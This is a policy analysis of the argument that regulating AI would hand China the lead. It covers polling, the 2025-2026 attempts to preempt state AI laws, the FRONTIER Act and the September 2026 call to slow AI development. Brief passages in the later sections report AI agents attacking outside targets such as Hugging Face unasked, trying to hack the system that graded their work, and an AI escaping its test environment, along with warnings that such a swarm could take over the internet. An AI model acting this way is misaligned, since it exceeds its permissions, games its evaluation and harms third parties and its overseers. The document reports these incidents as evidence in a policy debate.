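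Merely mentioning China seems to make little difference, but support for caution falls by perhaps 10 to 15 points among all voters when they hear that caution could put China ahead. The fall looks larger on the right, but the last row probably overstates it. Trump voters and Republicans overlap but aren't identical groups, and 16% of the MAGA voters chose neither option, while almost everyone in the Fox News poll chose one.

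There is no direct comparison for Democrats, so the effect on them could be anything from zero to about 15 points. They care less about American leadership, which suggests a smaller effect. But in the Gingrich project's poll, support for speed rose 14 points overall and 15 points among "New Majority" voters (its name for the broadly conservative coalition it studies), so people on the left must have moved nearly as much.

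Opposite shifts among older and younger voters may also cancel out in the overall results of the two Fox News polls. In May, when the question didn't mention China, voters aged 65 and over were the most protective, with 88% putting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 66% of those under 30. In December, when the question did mention China, the youngest voters were more cautious than the oldest. The words "global lead" may have led older voters to favor speed, or the word "innovation" may appeal to younger voters.

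All the trade-off questions are also based on the assumption that safety rules would make the United States lose much of its lead. A voter who picks speed in Politico's poll might still support a law like SB 53 after hearing how little it slows developers, so these polls probably understate support for mild rules.

### Experiments

Random assignment would deal with most of these problems, because two randomly chosen groups should differ only in what they read. The closest published experiment is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of a survey report by the Centre for the Governance of AI. All respondents read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race. Some then read a short news article, which came in three versions:

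- a National Security Council official arguing that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China
- Elon Musk warning that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war
- Stephen Hawking making a similar warning and appealing to common humanity

All respondents then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The second was that it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

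The article about staying ahead of China had little effect on either answer, and neither did Hawking's. GovAI reports that Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. People did not treat the two policies as opposites, and their answers on one were almost unrelated to their answers on the other (a correlation of −0.05).

In the one experiment of this kind, a warning about the race worked better than a call to win it. This is weak evidence for the debate of 2026, because GovAI (2019) published the report almost four years before ChatGPT and the statements were about weapons rather than safety rules. The control group had also read about China, so the experiment compared arguments about the race but did not test the effect of first mentioning it.

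*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people in seven countries to compare alternative designs for AI rules, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a warning about China either. It reports that support for AI regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States, and that political ideology did not predict support.

A better test would need roughly 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans for each version of the question, or somewhat more to allow for weighting, to detect a 10-point effect in each party. Change Research's April sample was probably large enough.

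### What voters think of the race

Few Americans think the United States has the AI lead that proponents of the disarmament argument warn it could lose. In June 2026, 36% of 3,488 adults said China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% said the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). Democrats chose China over the United States by 43% to 9%, and Republicans did so by 30% to 17%. Tests of the models that year suggested that the United States was ahead.

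This impression predates DeepSeek. In another of GovAI's experiments, 52% of those asked about China rated its AI research above average or the best in the world, while 46% of those asked about the United States said the same of American research. In Politico's 15-country poll, reposted as *People around the world see a winner on AI*, just over half of American respondents saw the United States as the dominant AI power. This seems to contradict Pew, but people may call a country dominant because of its companies and money. Pew's questionnaire (Pew Research Center, 2026) also let people answer "not sure", and a third did.

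A belief that China is ahead could make people want to hurry or make them feel that there is little left to lose, so its effect on the argument is unclear.

Most Americans want the United States to lead in AI. Pew Research Center found that 43% thought this was extremely or very important and another 34% thought it somewhat important. Among Republicans, 54% called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The share was 56% among people aged 65 and over and 26% among those under 30. RAND, a research institute, surveyed 2,000 adults in spring 2025 and asked them to rate the importance of American leadership from 0 to 10. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% gave it at least a 6 and 37% gave it a 10. Ratings of concern about Chinese leadership were almost identical.

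RAND concluded that the public agreed with the White House that winning the AI race should be a top national priority. Its data don't fully support that conclusion, because respondents didn't have to weigh leadership against anything else. AP-NORC asked people to rate several goals for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

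In RAND's survey, people more familiar with AI cared more about American leadership in it but were no more worried about China. If familiarity causes the difference, the public may care more about American leadership as AI use spreads. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Familiarity has not made people hostile to rules, though. Among the heaviest users in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 63% said the government had done too little.

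Voters come closest to the disarmament argument in doubting that China would keep its word. In the poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI, including 66% of Democrats and 82% of Republicans. In addition, 43% said a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than rapid AI development at home, and the parties differed by only ten points.

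Such distrust could make a mutual slowdown hard to sell. In May, Fox News found voters almost evenly divided between coordinating AI regulation with other countries (51%) and acting independently (49%). Balara reports that about six in ten Democrats favored coordination and about six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. Cooperation with allies was more popular in Gallup's 2025 survey, where 42% wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and only 14% wanted the country to work alone. Gallup also found that support for the American military building AI-enabled weapons depended on other nations doing so first, and a mutual slowdown relies on the same conditional thinking.

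### Which party voters trust

In a New York Times/Siena poll from mid-September 2026, Republicans led Democrats on AI by 42% to 40%, which was within the margin of error. AI was the only issue in the poll on which Republicans led, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Democrats led by seven points on both the economy and immigration. The age gap was large, with Republicans leading by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 and trailing by 32 among those under 30.

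Two weeks later AP-NORC found Democrats ahead by 23% to 21%, with 39% trusting neither party. A March NBC News survey of 1,000 registered voters had similar results, with 20% preferring Republicans, 19% preferring Democrats, and 33% saying neither party was good at dealing with AI (The Washington Times, 2026). Both parties score about half as much when people can choose neither, so the Republican lead came largely from making voters choose between two parties that many of them don't trust on AI.

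Ratings of Trump show the same effect. AP-NORC found 31% approving of his handling of AI and 67% disapproving. *Trump and AI* found 19% approving, 52% disapproving and 29% unsure. His net approval was almost the same in both polls, at −36 and −33, although both approval and disapproval were lower in the second. Among Republicans in that poll, 42% were unsure, so cues from political elites could still sway many of them.

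Answers split more along party lines when a question mentions leaders. In the winter survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Democrats and Republicans were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little to regulate AI. They were 65 points apart on whether Kamala Harris would have done better than Trump at regulating it, with 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying she would have. Even so, AI was the least partisan of the eight subjects on which the survey compared Harris and Trump. About a quarter of respondents expected no difference between the two on AI, more than on the economy, immigration or any other subject.

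Party differences on AI may also be recent. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt more concerned than excited in a June survey, apparently from 2025. In earlier years, Republicans had been more worried. By September 2026, Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to tell AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast. The questions differ, so this is only weak evidence that voters have begun to follow their parties' leaders.

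### From an opinion to a vote

In a July 2026 poll by Puck (2026), 2% of voters ranked AI as their most important issue and another 2% ranked it second. If all those who ranked it first voted on AI alone and backed candidates who favour regulation by three to one, they would add one percentage point to those candidates' margin, which could decide a very close race but few others. The warnings in September may have made AI more important to voters, though most still worried about older issues such as prices and health care.

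People's views of AI are also fairly changeable. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed the same 1,241 people twice, about four months apart, and their expectations of AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two surveys. A correlation of 1 would mean that nobody's relative position had changed.

Among the same people, opposition to new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61% between the two surveys, while the share who thought the government had done too little about AI hardly moved. A nearby data centre may affect voters' electricity bills, and they can blame a particular politician for it, but few could say who blocked a testing bill in committee. A Trump voter who told Politico that safety mattered more than beating China could easily vote for a senator who disagreed, which gives party leaders considerable freedom to ignore such polls.

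## The attempts to override state AI laws, 2025–2026

From May 2025, Republican leaders and the White House repeatedly argued for overriding state AI laws on the grounds that fifty sets of rules would help China. None of their proposals to Congress had become law by the November 2026 elections. On this issue, Republican leaders had less freedom to ignore opinion polls than party leaders may usually have.

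| Attempt | State laws it targets | Federal rules in their place | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May–July 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for ten years | None | The Senate struck it, 99–1 |
| NDAA, November–December 2025 | Republican leaders never published an agreed text | None agreed | Negotiators left it out |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Laws the administration considers "onerous", through lawsuits and funding conditions | None | State laws stand unless a court blocks them |
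| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development and others that burden AI unduly | Light rules and no new regulator | A request to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years | Safety plans, incident reports and audits | The sponsors turned its frontier rules into a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Referred to committee |

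### The patchwork claim

Supporters of preemption argue that complying with every state's AI laws takes money and time that a Chinese competitor can spend on its models. At a hearing in May 2025, Sam Altman told Ted Cruz that it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulation (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

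Eric Lucero, a Republican state lawmaker in Minnesota, replied that many other industries already deal with different state and local rules, according to the Associated Press article *How a GOP rift over tech regulation doomed a ban*. Insurers, for example, answer mainly to state regulators. But an insurer can sell a different policy in each state more easily than an AI lab can train a different model for each.

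The differences between state AI laws matter more than their number, and frontier developers still faced little variation between states in mid-2026. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), the transparency rules in California, New York and Illinois are substantially identical, although Illinois also requires audits. The laws that differ most cover chatbots, hiring and deepfakes, and they have little effect on model training.

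The complaint about a patchwork of state laws supports uniform rules but not lighter ones, because a single strict federal law would end the patchwork just as well as a ban on state laws. State laws also apply, at least on paper, to Chinese models used in the state, so suspending those laws would free DeepSeek from the same duties as OpenAI.

### The ten-year moratorium

The House passed Trump's budget bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May 2025. It included a moratorium that would have stopped states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. The main exceptions were for laws that treated AI like any other technology and laws that made AI easier to deploy. Adam Thierer had first proposed the idea a year earlier. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she hadn't known the moratorium was in the bill and would have voted no if she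 had, which would have been enough to defeat it.

Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money to fit the Senate's rules for reconciliation bills, according to Inside Privacy. The version his committee released on 5 June tied the moratorium to $500 million in new funds for a programme that extends broadband to places without it, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*.

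Such a condition works only on a state that needs the money. Split evenly, $500 million comes to $10 million a state, and California would probably have given that up to keep its power to regulate AI. If only that money was at stake, the moratorium would have put the most pressure on poor rural states, where nobody was building frontier models. Opponents warned that the wording could also endanger the programme's original $42 billion, of which California's share was almost $1.9 billion. If so, the moratorium threatened grants that Republican senators had promised to their own voters, and Axios (2025) reported that this risk was one of the main Republican objections.

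The moratorium was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025), and David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it from the White House. Howard Lutnick argued that it would let American companies build technology for the military "without interference from anti-innovation politicians". Ryan Fournier, the chairman of Students for Trump, wrote that it would stop California and New York "from handing our future to Communist China".

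Much of the opposition came from the right. The Heritage Foundation wanted the provision removed, as did the Republican governors and many Republican state lawmakers and attorneys general. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, went on Steve Bannon's show and told viewers to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists". Davis also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral.

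Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One was Megan Garcia of Florida, who was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the moratorium would give AI companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity". Her letter was hard to answer with the China argument, because a rule against chatbots encouraging suicide would hardly affect the race to build the most capable model.

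On the last weekend of June, Cruz tried to save the moratorium by negotiating with Marsha Blackburn. Their compromise cut it to five years and exempted child-safety laws and Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI copies of an artist's voice. But critics said states still couldn't have enforced any AI rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A requirement to check users' ages places some burden on a chatbot, so courts might have had to decide which child-safety laws survived.

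Cruz said that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Blackburn abandoned it less than 24 hours after making it, IAPP reported. She joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, in proposing to strike the whole provision. She told the Senate that it had failed to pass laws on online privacy and deepfakes, and that the states had passed them instead. She also had local reasons to side with the states. Nashville's music industry had championed the ELVIS Act, and five weeks after abandoning the compromise she announced that she was running for governor of Tennessee.

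The Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium shortly after four in the morning on 1 July. Even Cruz voted to remove it. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed the entire budget bill, voted against. Cruz listed China among those who "hated the moratorium", along with California's governor, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention the Republican governors who had also opposed it.

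The fight was much closer than the 99–1 vote suggests. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said that hours before the vote, the moratorium had still looked as if it might survive. Striking it took a simple majority, so if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted together, they needed only four Republicans. By IAPP's count, four Republican senators, including Blackburn, had vocally opposed the provision from the start. Once she left the deal, the moratorium's supporters were probably going to lose, and few senators would want to defend a losing provision on the record.

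Republican leaders also had to protect the larger budget bill. It passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice President Vance breaking the tie, so losing one more vote over AI would have defeated it. After the moratorium's defeat, AP asked the White House about Sacks's position, and the White House replied that Trump was "fully supportive" of the bill without the moratorium.

### The defence bill

By November 2025 Republican lawmakers were promoting preemption again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, hoped to attach it to the NDAA. On 18 November Trump publicly demanded one federal standard, either in the NDAA or in a separate bill. Without it, he wrote, "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

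The same groups objected. Ron DeSantis called the idea a subsidy to Big Tech, Josh Hawley and Sarah Huckabee Sanders opposed it, and 36 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to leave state laws alone. On 2 December Scalise said that leaders would look for another bill to attach the proposal to.

We can infer less about Republicans from this failure than from the July vote, because the NDAA needs 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats had little reason to help suspend state laws without getting federal rules in return, so preemption could have failed even if every Republican had supported it. Still, the episode tested Trump's influence. By then he had publicly endorsed preemption and named China as the reason, and prominent Republicans opposed him anyway.

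### The December 2025 order

Trump acted without Congress on 11 December by signing an executive order that described the United States as in "a race with adversaries for supremacy" in AI. He directed the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list the laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose some of the broadband money they had not spent on building networks. He also directed other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

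The order revived the link between state AI laws and federal broadband money that the Senate had rejected five months earlier. This is a legal weakness because Congress decides how to spend federal money, and states can argue that the president has no power to add conditions afterwards.

Without a federal AI law, the Justice Department can win its lawsuits only by showing that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal rule. Proving that the law inconveniences companies in other states isn't enough. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that bans the sale of pork from farms that confine breeding pigs too tightly, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states.

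Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in January 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which Trump's order had singled out for criticism. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. Colorado's legislature replaced the law that spring with SB 189, whose requirements Bullock describes as less onerous and friendlier to business. Colorado had already delayed the original law and its governor had long wanted changes, so the lawsuit was not the only reason for the replacement.

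The administration put pressure on Republican states too. In February the White House told Utah lawmakers that it opposed a Republican member's bill requiring AI companies to publish safety and child-protection plans. The bill did not pass. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and California's SB 53 took effect as planned in January.

Little of this affected the race with China. Colorado's original law was not aimed at the AI labs, and the frontier laws, which are more directly connected to the race, survived at least into the summer of 2026.

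### The March 2026 framework

The order also called for a proposal to Congress, and the White House released one on 20 March 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on AI development because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security. States would keep their general laws, including those that protect children, their control over where companies build data centres, and their rules for the government's own use of AI. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new regulator for AI.

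The China argument was stronger for preemption limited to AI development than for the 2025 moratorium. A state law on how laboratories train models could plausibly affect the American lead, but one on children's chatbots probably couldn't. The narrower scope would also have avoided some of the fights that sank the moratorium.

But the framework offered too little to Democrats who wanted federal rules for frontier developers. The five House Democrats who responded with their own bill wanted to protect state laws rather than negotiate over them. Representative Jay Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democratic partner for a preemption bill.

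### The Great American AI Act

Representative Lori Trahan finally agreed to work with Obernolte, saying that the hacking ability of Claude Mythos had motivated her. In June 2026 they released a draft, the Great American AI Act, which offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development.

The draft would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and pay private organisations to assess their precautions, under rules written by the Commerce Department. CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have licensed those organisations, and the draft authorised $100 million a year for it, up from $15 million. State attorneys general could have helped enforce the rules, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan.

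Trahan's office wrote that the draft would "federalize" some state laws, such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and remove others without an equivalent. It named two California laws that would be removed. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the other includes a requirement to watermark AI-generated images, audio and video. The office wrote that the draft would preserve laws on what happens after a model is deployed, as well as general laws on civil rights, consumer privacy and child sexual abuse material.

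Bullock, a researcher on AI law, thought courts would read the draft more broadly. The draft would override any state law "specifically regulating" the development of a model, and it defined development to include training, fine-tuning and testing before release. Bullock expected courts to ask what a state law did in practice, as the Supreme Court had in a 2012 case about slaughterhouses. Federal law prevented states from regulating slaughterhouse operations, but California had banned the sale of meat from animals too weak to walk. The Court decided that the sales ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated.

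The same reasoning could also apply to laws that protect children. Idaho's chatbot law applies to the companies that operate chatbots, but a company might have to change how it trains its model to comply. If so, a court could treat the law as regulating development and block it. Bullock also thought the draft would almost certainly override the part of a Texas law that forbids developing AI in order to produce child sexual abuse material.

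Bullock called the draft's federal rules the best yet proposed but concluded that the bill as written would do more harm than good. In Bullock's view, the greatest harm would be the loss of stronger laws that states might pass from 2027 to 2029, as AI became more dangerous. This objection is serious, but it depends on Congress doing nothing more in those three years. The freeze would then expire, and Trahan's office presented the expiration as a way to keep Congress involved.

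The draft had few defenders in either party's leadership, and its opponents ranged from industry groups to trade unions. Bullock suggested a one-for-one exchange instead: Congress would override only state rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. Bullock predicted that most safety and child-protection advocates would then support the bill or at least stop opposing it.

### The FRONTIER Act

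Obernolte and Trahan proposed something close to that exchange on 23 July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more members from each party. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the three areas Bullock had named. States would keep their laws protecting minors, their general laws and their rules for companies that deploy or use AI, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The office named the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets. The override would be narrower than before, but it could last longer because the office listed no three-year limit this time.

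The federal duties increase with a developer's size:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model it deploys and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
- A company with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to follow a published safety framework and undergo an annual audit.
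- Above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, it would need a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether its precautions were adequate.

The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. Consecutive provisional and final orders could stop work on a model for about four and a half months, roughly the low end of estimates of the American lead. The order would apply only to the dangerous model, and the developer could challenge it in court. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

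The sponsors nevertheless presented the bill as a way to stay ahead. Obernolte said it would ensure that the United States "remains the global leader in AI", according to his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited an AI system that had escaped from its developer's test environment that week. She said that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". Houchin used the race with China to argue for federal rules, whereas supporters of preemption in 2025 had used it to argue for suspending state rules without replacing them.

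Safety advocates disagreed about the new version. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption in a statement that Capitol Releases republished. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and to the lack of a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

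Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a committee vote in September. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, he also wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

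A revised outline in November 2026 reportedly lets states keep laws that are stronger than the federal one, which would make the federal rules a minimum instead of a maximum. This would address Bullock's worry about future risks and make the bill easier for Democrats to support. But developers would have to comply with the federal law and any stricter state laws, so the bill would give up most of what the patchwork claim was meant to achieve. The industry and the White House would then have much less reason to accept the federal duties.

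### Where the China argument lost Republicans

The Republicans who defeated the moratorium in 2025 didn't deny that China was a threat. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation told AP that everyone in the conservative movement agreed "we need to beat China" but had "different prescriptions for doing so". The China argument united the White House, congressional leaders and much of the industry behind preemption. It didn't keep the support of the few Republican senators whose votes decided the matter, because opponents could name a Tennessee law or a broadband grant that their states might lose, and supporters couldn't show that any particular state law would put China ahead.

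Distrust of the technology companies further weakened the argument. Thierer told AP that Republican hostility to Big Tech had been "the differentiating factor" in the defeat. Many conservatives believed social media companies had stifled speech during the pandemic and around elections, and did not want to free the same industry from state laws. It probably mattered to them that Meta and Microsoft were behind the warning about China.

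It is less clear how much Republicans cared about states' powers as a principle. Blackburn agreed to a five-year moratorium when she thought it protected children and musicians, but withdrew her support after a day. She later drafted legislation that would override conflicting state laws. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the moratorium but wanted Congress to set "some clear guardrails" on national security and interstate commerce, while states dealt with matters that affected their residents. The FRONTIER Act divides federal and state responsibilities similarly, but no Republican senator has yet had to vote on it.

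## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and Washington's answer

During the fights over state laws, most of the big AI companies wanted fewer rules, and their allies in Washington warned that anything else would help China. In September 2026 the heads of several of those companies asked for AI development to slow down. Trump repeated the China argument the next day, which suggests that the White House was not making it only as a favour to the industry.

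### The call

Pressure for a slowdown had been building inside the companies since the summer. In June, the Anthropic Institute published an essay that raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause (Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026). In July, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace AI development, though they did not ask for a slowdown itself, according to Stanciuc (*Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

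Around 9 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) quotes his claim that AI developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on making models behave as intended, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

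On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because models were helping to build their successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the system that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reduced this to a warning about "as little as six months". Amodei said this could happen if the swarm behaved as badly as OpenAI's, not that it would.

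The essay proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order.

| Step | Who would act | What they would do | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Give outsiders ongoing, employee-like access so that they can check safety commitments and report incidents | The company's consent, or a law; Anthropic committed itself at once |
| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries | Agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress" | Government support, because some of this coordination is legally difficult |
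| Global coordination | The United States and other democracies, with authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as possible | A way to verify compliance |

The evaluators have a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

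Amodei claimed that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, which is doubtful if only the democracies slow down. Suppose American companies go at half speed for two years, which gives safety researchers one extra year. China would gain 12 months on the United States if its progress did not depend on American progress, and six months if half of it did. An eight-month American lead would survive only if more than a third of China's progress depended on American progress, and nobody knows the real share. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* relies on this dependence to argue that a domestic slowdown would slow China too.

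Amodei could reply that the third step, which combines talks with China and continued export controls, would protect the lead. But China has little reason to accept both. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) expects Beijing to refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade until China agrees to a mutual deal. That may be more realistic than hoping for goodwill, but the slowdown would then depend on the United States first winning a trade fight.

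China first responded by rejecting the idea. Leicht and Singer (2026) wrote in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* that its foreign ministry had called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering", but they thought China's position might change once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. For the moment, the rejection supported premise 4 of the disarmament argument, that China would not match a slowdown.

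### What the other company heads agreed to

Altman agreed the same day and said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment, Stanciuc reported. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, wrote on social media that they agreed on the need for a slower pace. Satya Nadella of Microsoft also indicated that he agreed. In these accounts, Altman was the only one of the four who made a commitment on behalf of a company.

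The company heads did not agree on a speed either. Three days later, Leicht and Singer pointed out that the industry had yet to decide whether "paced" development meant limiting what models can do, limiting computing power, or changing the balance between selling current models and building new ones. They had heard little substantive response to Amodei's ideas from the rest of the industry.

Some critics doubted the motive behind the call. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that freezes everyone's position suits the company in front, as the charge of regulatory capture implies. But a company about to sell shares usually attracts investors by promising faster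 growth, so a call to slow down was an odd pitch. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei had told critics in August that it "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried to make proposals that put frontier companies at a disadvantage.

### How Washington answered

The table matches the main answers to the five premises of the disarmament argument: (1) a lead is valuable, (2) it is small enough to lose, (3) slowing down would erase much of it, (4) China would not slow down too, and (5) a Chinese lead would be worse than the risks of going fast.

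| Speaker | Answer | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, 13 September | "whoever wins AI wins" | 1, and 3 by implication |
| Trump, 14 September | The danger is "a hoax" | 5, by denying the risks of going fast |
| Trump, 22 September | The United States leads China "by a lot" | 1, but it weakens 2 |
| Jensen Huang of Nvidia | The risks are overblown | 5 |
| David Sacks, 13 September | Companies can slow down by themselves | None, and it conflicts with 3 |
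| Speaker Johnson, 13 September | Guardrails, but without losing the edge over China | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Hakeem Jeffries, 13 September | Congress should act "so that we can slow down" | Rejects the conclusion without disputing a premise |

Nobody in the table used premise 4, although Beijing had just given them good evidence for it. Trump relied more on denying the danger. He told reporters in Ireland that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day, in a live phone call to a conference where Huang was speaking, he said that robots would not take over the world. If he is right, a slowdown has no benefit and the China argument is unnecessary. But if he is wrong, the value of winning is not enough reason to reject a slowdown, because a country can lose control of its own AI while it is ahead.

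Trump also suggested that winning would help with the risks, Superville and Tang reported. This is plausible, since the country with the best AI may also have the best defences against other people's AI. But the Hugging Face attack came from an American company's agents, and a bigger lead over China would not have stopped them.

At the United Nations on 22 September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also said there that the United States was leading China "by a lot". That claim weakens his case against a slowdown, because a country with a large lead can give up some of it for safety. Independent tests suggest that the lead is smaller than he said, which makes his case stronger than his claim implied.

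Trump and Sacks disagreed about what regulation would do to the leading companies. Garekar reported that Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks thought the leaders wanted regulation because it would protect them from newer competitors. Both men cited these supposed effects as evidence that the warnings were insincere, but the same rules can hardly bankrupt the leading companies and also protect them from competition.

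In Congress, Johnson wanted safety measures so that AI "doesn't run away" and proposed summoning the industry's leaders to "one big meeting", but said "we don't need everybody to panic right now". Jeffries endorsed slower development outright, going further than most Democratic leaders had before, but did not explain how he would stop China from catching up. He also criticised Republican leaders for letting members go home for the rest of September. Neither he nor Johnson said what a law should contain.

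### Can the companies slow down by themselves?

Sacks accepted in his reply that slowing down might be responsible. He wrote that he would support a company holding back if its unreleased models were frightening enough, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

This is hard to reconcile with Sacks's warning in June that "every month counts" against China. The United States loses the same time whether a company slows down voluntarily or a federal agency orders it to. Sacks may have expected the companies to do nothing or to stop only briefly, or he may care more about keeping the government out of the decision than about the lead. In either case, he was objecting to federal power rather than to lost time.

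He is right that a company can do some things alone. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to let in outside evaluators. Sacks also pointed to the companies' "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. He meant this as an accusation of selfishness, but that exposure might also lead a company to hold back a dangerous model even if no law required it. However, a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to discourage it from risking much greater damage, and nobody would be left to sue over the worst outcomes that Coxon described.

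The larger problem is that a company that slows down bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that five equally matched companies are competing. Each one that slows down reduces the risk of disaster by an amount worth 4 to every company, and loses 10 in business if the others carry on. A company that slows down alone is therefore worse off by 6. If all five slow down, none loses business to the others and each gains 20. But if only four slow down, the fifth still gains 16 and can take some of their customers. It does better by carrying on if those customers are worth more than 4.

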